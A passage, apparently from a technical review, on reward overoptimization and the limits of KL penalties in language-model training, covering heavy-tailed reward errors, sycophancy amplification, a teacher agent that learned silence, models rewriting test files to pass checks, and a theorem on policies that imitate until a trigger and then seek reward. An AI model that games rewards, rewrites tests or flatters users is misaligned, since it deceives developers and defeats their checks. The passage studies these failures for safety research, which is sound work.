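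The two meanings can conflict. Suppose a developer caps the x⁻³ power-law reward at 1,000, divides it by 1,000 and draws 1,024 answers. The estimate of κ would be about 0.002, which counts as an extremely light tail in *Best-of-Tails*, because almost every answer scores far below the maximum. Yet a policy can still gain about 10 points on the original scale, even with the cap, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

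Hsu and colleagues use κ to decide how strongly to favour answers with high r. When κ is small, their method weights answers by almost exp(r/λ), as a KL penalty would, where λ sets the strength of selection. When κ is large, it moves towards weights that grow only linearly with r. They tested it with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. True reward often fell under ordinary best-of-n as n grew to 1,024, and it stopped improving early under the linear rule. The adaptive method reached higher true reward than the linear rule and avoided the decline. Estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts, so one fixed rule is unlikely to suit them all. These results don't show whether the reward models' errors were heavy-tailed in the sense that makes a KL limit fail.

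### Why light tails do not prevent overoptimization

Kwa and colleagues noticed that their measurements seemed hard to reconcile with earlier results. Their theory predicts that optimization keeps improving true utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of that utility, but Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward rose and then fell.

The shape of the 2022 curves makes it unlikely that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, had heavy-tailed errors. Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases the expected highest score by about a third if scores are Gaussian, but nearly quadruples it if they follow the x⁻³ power law. The proxy rewards in the 2022 experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, as expected if the tails are light.

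Their preferred explanation is that error and utility are dependent. A policy that seeks out errors may find them mostly in answers with particular faults. The tilted policy shows how this works. It multiplies the total probability of all answers with utility v by

exp(v/β) · (average of exp(X/β) among those answers)

and then renormalizes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar factor for a reward that mixes a true and a spurious component. The second factor is the same at every v if error is independent of utility, but it can outweigh the first if errors are larger or more variable among bad answers.

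Suppose, for example, that the reference policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model gives one point for every 50 words above the average. The proxy reward is then z, the answer's length in standard deviations above the average. Suppose true utility is z − z²/4, so extra words help up to 300 words and then become padding. The error, z²/4, is light-tailed, but it depends on length, as utility does. The tilted policy shifts the average length and leaves the spread unchanged.

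| KL (nats) | Average length (words) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 400 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 | 500 | 6 | −3 |

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true utility is d(√2 − d/2). Gao and colleagues fitted the same form to best-of-n. A Q-Q plot of this reward model's scores would show a perfect Gaussian.

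Errors can also make average utility decline under stricter selection even if they average zero at every level of utility. In the earlier counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, only answers with utility between −1 and 1 have noisy scores. If we accept only answers above a minimum proxy reward, their average utility peaks at about 0.74 when the minimum is about 1. It falls to about 0.32 when the minimum is 4, which roughly the top 2% of answers pass, then slowly climbs towards 1 as the minimum rises further.

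Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for bounded utility and Gaussian errors whose variance depends on utility. As n grows, best-of-n converges to the utility level with the noisiest scores, even if that level is worse than a random answer's average. For example, suppose half of all answers are good, with utility 1 and an error standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with utility 0 and an error standard deviation of 2. A KL penalty with β = 3 raises the share of good answers from 50% to 54%. The share is 50% at β = 1.5 and only 2% at β = 0.5.

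Even when a reward model's error is independent of quality, stronger optimization can lower average quality under some methods, such as best-of-n. Suppose quality is standard Gaussian and the reward model is accurate, except that it gives a 10-point bonus to a random 1% of answers. This error is bounded and independent of quality, but average quality under best-of-n is about 1.5 at n = 20, 0.8 at n = 200 and 2.5 at n = 10,000. In the middle of this range, the sample usually contains one or two answers with the bonus, and best-of-n picks one of them. Gui and colleagues show that quality cannot dip this way if the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, as Gaussian errors do. For the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, independence alone prevents such dips, provided the optimum exists.

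### Evidence of dependence in trained reward models

When a program can check answers, researchers can test directly whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all involving coding, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average.

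For three of these models, best-of-n reduced accuracy from the start. Selecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers, rather than taking a single answer, lowered the proportion of correct programs by 7.6 percentage points for Nemotron-340B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. The Starling model may be the one that Kwa and colleagues measured. Independent errors cannot make selected answers worse than random ones, so these models' errors must have depended on whether the program was correct.

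The width of the upper tail of scores did not help to identify the cases where limiting n would improve results. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top-scoring answers identified these cases much better, at 0.98, but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97, so developers may not need a special test of the tail to find them.

Dependence can also come from how developers use a reward model. In a separate test, Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 8B reward model 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no statistically supported decline when the model received the question and answer in the usual format. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The clear decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the changed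 format was probably at least partly responsible.

### Strong, weak and benign outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi study Goodhart's law without assuming independence. They classify the outcome by what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes extremely strict. With no Goodhart effect, the goal approaches its maximum and the proxy remains correlated with it among the selected options. In the benign case, that correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it approaches its minimum. These definitions differ somewhat from those in earlier work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, which relied more on the correlation.

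Their main light-tailed result covers utility V and error X that are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high minimum proxy reward m,

average utility ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, utility rises by 0.67 per point of m if utility and error are independent, 0.62 if c = 0.3 and 0.78 if c = −0.3. Utility rises faster when the covariance is negative because a high proxy reward then requires more utility to offset the error. The result assumes that utility has a larger variance than error. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative, and stricter selection then makes utility fall without limit.

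When the goal V and the error X are jointly Gaussian, average utility is linear in proxy reward, so it cannot rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. This is true for their Gaussian case but not in general, because their classification gives other results for other light-tailed cases.

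| Error | Relation to utility | Result of extreme selection | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent | Utility keeps rising | Benign |
| Power law, with light-tailed utility | Independent | Utility returns to its starting level | Weak |
| Gaussian, only for middling answers | Dependent | Utility approaches 1, though it has no upper limit | Weak |
| Gaussian, larger for bad answers | Dependent | Only bad answers remain | Strong |
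| Excess credit for length | Dependent | Utility falls without limit | Strong |

So the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic counts as weak here, while an ordinary preference for long answers can produce a strong effect. A heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal can also produce a strong effect, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small.

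### Two different failures

Dependence between error and utility is enough to cause ordinary overoptimization, while catastrophic Goodhart can arise from heavy-tailed error alone. The two also respond differently to a KL limit. In the length example, a developer who stops at 2 nats gets the best available result, and stopping at 0.5 nats still gives three quarters of it. With heavy-tailed errors, no positive KL budget protects the result this way.

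The two problems also look different in a trained model. Someone who reads a few dozen answers will probably notice padding but miss the rare, extreme answers described in the heavy-tail theorems.

The same habit can cause either failure, depending on how fast the score grows with it. If the reward model in the length example gave a score of e^z instead of z, its ranking of answers would not change, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. But the scores would be lognormally distributed, which is heavy-tailed, and the KL-penalized objective would no longer have an optimum.

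## When bad behaviour lies close to the reference policy

A KL penalty discourages behaviour that is unlikely under the reference policy, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. Training can therefore amplify bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows fairly often while incurring only a small penalty, even if rewards are bounded and no answer has an extreme score.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, derives a formula that applies to any behaviour. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Moving from the reference policy to the tilted policy changes the behaviour's frequency by

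Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. Suppose the proxy reward gives flattering answers one point more than other answers, and β is 0.5. If the reference policy flatters in 20% of its answers, the tilted policy flatters in 65%, at a KL divergence of only 0.47 nats. If the reference policy flatters once in a million answers, the tilted policy does so about seven times in a million.

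### What an imitator cannot rule out

The reference policy is usually a language model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that keeping a policy close to such a model does not necessarily keep it close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose a trusted person never deletes a user's files, but the imitator gives deletion a 1% chance. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator counts as an excellent predictor. A policy that matches the imitator, including the 1% chance of deletion, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person. Training keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small, which forces the imitator to assign some probability to everything the person does but barely discourages it from assigning probability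 to things the person never does.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It averages the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of b bits an initial weight of 2^(−b) and then increasing the weight of programs that predict the data well. The theorem supposes that an event E happens for the first time. For any target v below the highest achievable proxy reward, some policy then exceeds v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is less than

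0.69 · [K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d] nats

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given task. The tasks are computing the proxy reward U, recognizing the event E, and computing the product of v and ξ, where ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that joins these programs. The paper divides by log 2 (about 0.69) instead of multiplying by it, which makes the limit looser but still true.

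The proof starts from any program that predicts the person. A second program can behave identically until E happens and then pursue the proxy reward. Suppose this takes 30 extra bits. Because E has never happened, past data can't distinguish the two programs, so the second keeps at least 2^(−30) of the first one's weight. Summed over all programs, this means the imitator assigns the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least about one in a billion once E happens. Switching to that policy therefore adds at most 21 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it then runs.

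More data about the person hardly helps. It makes new events more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a particular step number counts as an event, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A policy can imitate the person until such a moment and save its KL budget for afterwards. The K(v · ξ) term can also grow with the history, although the paper describes the result as independent of the amount of data. This growth is also slow, because v can be adjusted to make the product a round number, which takes only a few dozen bits to specify even for a history containing a billion bits of information.

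The theorem implies danger only if near-maximal proxy reward requires unacceptable behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to discover that behaviour. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network might give no weight to a program that behaves well until some arbitrary event. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so a problem with it should worry people building increasingly careful predictors.

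They do not conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference policy can never do something to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability, does not rule this out. Under a cap on that distance, only actions that maximize proxy reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is the trusted person.

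### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model, which they used without instruction training. The model played a student, and an agent with the same model as its reference policy played the teacher. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

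The team could not find a fixed penalty coefficient that worked. A weak penalty became irrelevant once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning at all. They instead built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation into the agent's network. The network mixed its own token probabilities with the reference policy's in whatever proportion kept the KL divergence within that budget.

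With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it used almost its whole budget to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting conversations.

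| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against 20-nat agent | Reference policy, 88.7% | Reference policy, 96.0% |
| Reference policy against 10-nat agent | Reference policy, 84.7% | Reference policy, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Silence added little to the KL penalty because a language model tends to continue a pattern once it has begun. Suppose the reference policy gives an empty turn a 1% chance at first, 20% after one empty turn, and 95% after two or more. Forty silent turns then add about 8 nats of KL divergence, most of it from the first two. If every turn added as much as the first, the total would be 184 nats.

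This also makes KL divergence per token a misleading measure. The team retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average budget per token. The agents were silent about as often as before with a total budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. They infer, plausibly but without measuring it, that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the reference policy.

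The paper calls the limit fairly tight, but by the usual best-of-n formula, 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of 60,000 conversations, and 20 nats to choosing the best of more than a billion. The evidence comes from three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had earned too little reward. The experiment shows that amplifying simple behaviour can take little KL divergence. It does not test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking is simple, since silence would be a simple strategy whatever the reward.

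### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

Suppose two models are equally plausible. One predicts that the teacher answers 90% of the time and stays silent 10% of the time, and the other predicts that the teacher always answers. An ordinary imitator averages them and gives silence a 5% chance, so a policy that is always silent has a KL divergence of 3 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator answers 90% of the time, asks for help 10% of the time, and never stays silent, so no finite KL budget allows silence.

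If the rule for keeping models is lenient enough, the correct model of the person very probably never leaves the set. In that case, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person.

This guarantee has drawbacks. A lenient rule keeps more models, which disagree more often, and sometimes no policy is close to the imitator. The agent must then be free to stop, ideally with someone available to take over. An earlier theorem limits the requests for help by showing that the sum of their cubed probabilities over time is finite. But a request probability of t^(−0.4) at step t satisfies this condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

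Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because computing the pessimistic imitator exactly is infeasible. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible possibility. They also acknowledge that tying an agent to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

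### Hacking a program that checks answers

Verifiable rewards can have the same problem, because a checking program may accept bad answers that the reference policy already gives. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles designed to make cheating possible. The model must combine three or four integers to reach a target, then return its solution with an unchanged test file. The proxy reward comes from running the solution against the returned test file, so the model can earn full reward by rewriting the test. The gold reward uses the original test.

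The team first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated, and used the resulting model as the reference policy. They then applied reinforcement learning with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate, measured as the gap between proxy and gold reward, ended above 96% for all three coefficients.

The paper's method, VARL, reduced the hacking rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. VARL trains a second network to distinguish the example solutions from the policy's answers, then multiplies the proxy reward by that network's estimate of how likely an answer is to be one of the examples. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the second network had learned to detect it.

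Damani and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because hacked programs reuse many of the reference policy's tokens and local patterns. They contrast a penalty on tokens with a judgment of the whole answer, but the KL divergences of the individual tokens add up to the divergence for the whole answer, so measuring by token isn't the problem. KL divergence depends on how likely a change is, not on what it means. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing a test's condition with "True", always doing so adds 6.9 nats to the divergence, the same as always making an equally unlikely change to a comment. One proposed alternative measures divergence over the states a policy reaches instead of over its actions.

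The coefficients were also very small. If the reference policy cheated in 10% of its answers, as its training examples did, a policy that always cheated would have a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from it. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023 points, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. A much stronger penalty would probably have reduced hacking, but it would also have held back correct solutions.

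### The mix of accepted answers

When a program gives every accepted answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, correct answers and hacks get the same reward. For each prompt, the tilted policy therefore produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. The table shows a prompt for which the reference policy is right 20% of the time and cheats 10% of the time.

| β | Correct | Hacked | Rejected |
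|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

At this optimum, every accepted answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves 20% of problems, the optimal policy therefore solves at least 20%, and at most 80% of its answers are hacks. Damani and colleagues observed 96%, so training must have ended some distance from the optimum, and the small KL divergence that hacking requires cannot fully explain the result.

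*Wrong the Same Way* identifies one way that training can change the mix. Its experiments used a small network (about 100,000 parameters) that answered 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and on average 12.8% of the probability it gave to the two accepted answers was on the wrong one.

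| Where the checker accepts a given wrong answer | Hacked share of accepted answers after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On one problem only | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| On all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The same parameters produce the answers to every problem. If 63 problems reject a wrong answer, training makes it less likely on those problems, and the shared parameters carry some of that reduction over to the one problem that accepts it. If every problem accepts the answer, training doesn't make it less likely. The 16.0% average is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. But with a learning rate three times higher, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared.

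A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's mix. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, a coefficient of 0.3 lowered accuracy to 82.1%, mainly because restoring the original mix limits accuracy to about 87%. The rest of the loss presumably comes from rejected answers, which a penalty this strong does not eliminate.

The penalty's pull toward the reference policy helps when training would otherwise produce a worse mix of behaviours. Rewriting a test file works on every Countdown-Code puzzle, so it resembles the wrong answer that all 64 problems accept. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this explains the hacking in an earlier study of the same puzzles, but does not test the idea. Its own penalty experiments used only the lower learning rate, at which that wrong answer became only slightly more common on average, so the penalty's benefit is still mostly a prediction.

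The penalty can also help when a hack starts out as the most likely accepted answer. Ordinary policy-gradient training favours accepted answers that are already more probable, even if problems share no parameters. In the theoretical model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that had the highest initial probability. A penalty would prevent that collapse but leave the hack with its original large share.

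No penalty can reliably distinguish hacks from correct answers using the checker's verdicts alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by taking two accepted programs, one correct and one hacked, and swapping their labels. The training record is the same under both labellings, so any adjustment that makes the hack rarer under one makes the correct program rarer under the other. The proof covers regularization because regularization uses only the policy and the checker. The proof rules out a guarantee for every labelling, but a penalty can still help if the reference policy happens to favour correct answers.

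Repairing the checker avoids this limit, but which errors developers repair matters as much as how many. At the higher learning rate in *Wrong the Same Way*, removing a wrong answer that the checker accepted for every problem gave 38 points more accuracy than removing the same number of errors that each affected one problem.

### What developers do now

Recent training recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open-weight models, as examples of recipes that dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. One reason to drop it, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), is that the policy can then change more. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero and relies on clipping to limit each update.

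Other developers keep the penalty, often to make training more stable. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a model for research on catalytic materials, uses it to prevent deteriorating language, format changes and "exploitative outputs", and reports that it stabilizes training. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* also cites work in which carefully designed penalties improved both reasoning and stability. It adds that the objective needs a KL term to have a non-degenerate optimum. With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, for example, a policy that always repeats one accepted answer scores as well as any other.

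A KL penalty can stabilize training without measuring divergence from a fixed starting model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rate rose during training on tasks with sparse rewards when the researchers removed the KL term. That term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of answers, so, like clipping, it limited only how fast the policy changed.

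Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the KL penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. Keeping a weak penalty may not prevent it either, as Liu and colleagues found with a language-model judge.

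## Alternatives to the KL penalty

Developers who find a KL penalty too weak can measure the distance from the reference policy with a different divergence, limit the reward itself, or change how each training step responds to the reward. Most of these methods limit the damage from reward errors. Only a few guarantee anything about true utility, and those guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to check.

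### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and a logarithm grows slowly. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives with probability one in a million, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 999,999.

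This stronger penalty on large ratios limits how much any policy can gain. Write w for π(y)/π_ref(y), and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. The gain in average reward equals the reference policy's average of (w − 1)(r − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)², which is √χ², times the square root of the average of (r − μ)², which is σ. So

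gain ≤ σ√χ²

The chi-squared limit requires only a finite variance, while the corresponding KL limit, σ√(2 · KL), requires tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The chi-squared limit applies to losses as well as gains, so limiting chi-squared divergence also limits how far true utility can fall.

Policies can exploit the power-law reward under any KL limit, but not under a chi-squared limit, because the reward has finite variance. The table uses the policies constructed earlier, each of which raises average reward by about 15.

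| Threshold for an extreme reward | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

Chi-squared divergence grows as the extreme answers become rarer. Any policy that gains 15 on this reward must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, and capping the divergence at 3 would limit the gain to 1.5.

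Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes both. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)]^(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approaches the log of the largest probability ratio as α grows. For the policy in the first row of the table, these three values are 0.15, 11.5 and 16.1 nats.

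Limits on higher-order divergences protect against heavier tails. A limit on the divergence of order α caps the gain whenever the reward's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite. If the tail were P(X > x) = x^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite, and the same construction would drive chi-squared divergence to zero. A limit of order 4 would still cap the gain, because it requires only a finite moment of order 4/3.

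### The best policy under each limit

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that earns the most reward within a given Rényi budget. Unless the budget is loose enough to allow only top-scoring answers, the policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max{r(y) − t, 0}^(1/(α − 1))

The budget determines the threshold t, and the policy never gives answers that score below it. An answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared limit, where α is 2.

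Slower growth helps when the highest scores are the least reliable. In the three-answer example from the first section, the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The reward model overrates C, a padded summary. True utility started at 0.40 and peaked at 0.47 under a KL penalty.

| Chi-squared budget | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average proxy reward | Average true utility |
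|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The peak is higher, but true utility still rises and then falls, so the developer has to choose the right budget. The higher peak depends on the reward model scoring C incorrectly. If C's score were accurate, a KL limit would give more true utility per nat of KL divergence.

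### Quantilizers

As the order α grows, the exponent 1/(α − 1) approaches zero, and the probability of every answer above the threshold is multiplied by nearly the same factor. The limit is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to full maximization. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and samples from a fixed top fraction, leaving the relative probabilities of those answers unchanged.

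A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the reference policy's answers, ranked by reward, makes no answer more than 100 times likelier than it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes some disaster once in a billion answers, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10 million, however badly the reward model misjudges the disaster. The expected harm from any source also rises at most a hundredfold. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is log(100), or 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats could cause the same disaster in about a quarter of its answers.

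Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. This helps explain why it resists the heavy-tail failure that can occur under a KL limit.

The guarantee limits damage only relative to the reference policy, so it is weak against behaviour the reference policy already shows. If the reference policy cheats in 10% of its answers and the reward model scores cheating highest, every answer in the top 1% may be a cheat. For the same reason, a quantilizer does not guarantee improvement, and the choice of fraction matters. In the three-answer example, choosing from the top half gives B 80% of the time and raises true utility to 0.80, while choosing from the top tenth always gives C.

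### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to training directly on human comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO defines an answer's implicit reward as β · log w, where w is again the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. χPO uses β · (w + log w) instead, which is equivalent to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence.

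The extra term sharply limits how much more likely an answer can become. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, DPO's optimal policy can make an answer up to about e²⁰, or 485 million, times more likely. The limit under χPO is 1 + 1/β, or 21 times.

Huang and colleagues chose chi-squared divergence because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. The average size of the reward model's errors on the new policy's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 for a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 3, and at most 1 for a policy with a divergence of 99. KL divergence gives no comparable limit on the average error.

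An example adapted from their paper shows the difference. Suppose the data consists of 100 comparisons between a reference policy's answers. Half the time, the policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives two unusual answers 0.5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The rest of the time, it gives a worthless answer. There is a 13% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. With β = 0.1, the resulting policies are as follows.

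| Policy | Safe answer | Overrated answer | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty (DPO) | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Mixed penalty (χPO) | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO can do better here with a heavier penalty, but it reaches only about 0.42 even with the best coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that in harder versions of the problem, DPO fails with every coefficient.

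The main theorem for χPO guarantees a policy nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The bound on the shortfall is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is one plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy to the policy χPO is measured against. The reference policy has C = 1, so with enough data χPO's policy cannot be much worse than the reference. DPO's known guarantees instead depend on how well the data cover every policy it might choose, including very bad ones.

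This guarantee against overoptimization is narrow because it assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their true utility as the score, and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. If labelers favour padded answers, χPO will learn to pad. The limit also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know.

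The paper's experiments compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

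With the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods did equally well within the margin of error. χPO did better when training ran too long or the penalty was too weak. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so the comparison shows that it tolerates poor settings better but gives little evidence that its best performance is higher.

### Divergence over the states an agent visits

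An agent that acts over many steps can choose nearly the same actions as its reference policy at every step and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

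One alternative to the KL penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each state and take each action there. These frequencies are hard to calculate, so a second network learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and its output is used to estimate the ratio of the frequencies.

Their theorem assumes that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the states and actions of the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1. By the chi-squared limit, the average of this remainder can rise by at most √χ². Subtracting its largest possible contribution gives

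true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

Suppose a policy raises proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 4. If ρ is 0.9, true reward must have risen by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.46, so true reward may have fallen.

A developer can maximize the right-hand side without knowing the true reward of any new behaviour. The reference policy scores zero on it, so the policy that maximizes it must have at least as high a true reward as the reference policy. But the maximum may be zero, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The developer also needs a reliable estimate of ρ, because the guarantee may not hold if the estimate is too high.

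For single answers, a small enough chi-squared budget guarantees improvement if proxy reward and true utility are positively correlated. Until the optimal policy drops an answer, each answer's probability ratio is a linear function of its proxy reward, so the gain in true utility is proportional to the covariance between proxy reward and true utility. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.49, and true utility rises steadily until the policy drops answer A at a budget of 1.22. An agent in a changing environment cannot freely set how often each state occurs, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is difficult to guarantee in general.

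They tested the method in five environments:

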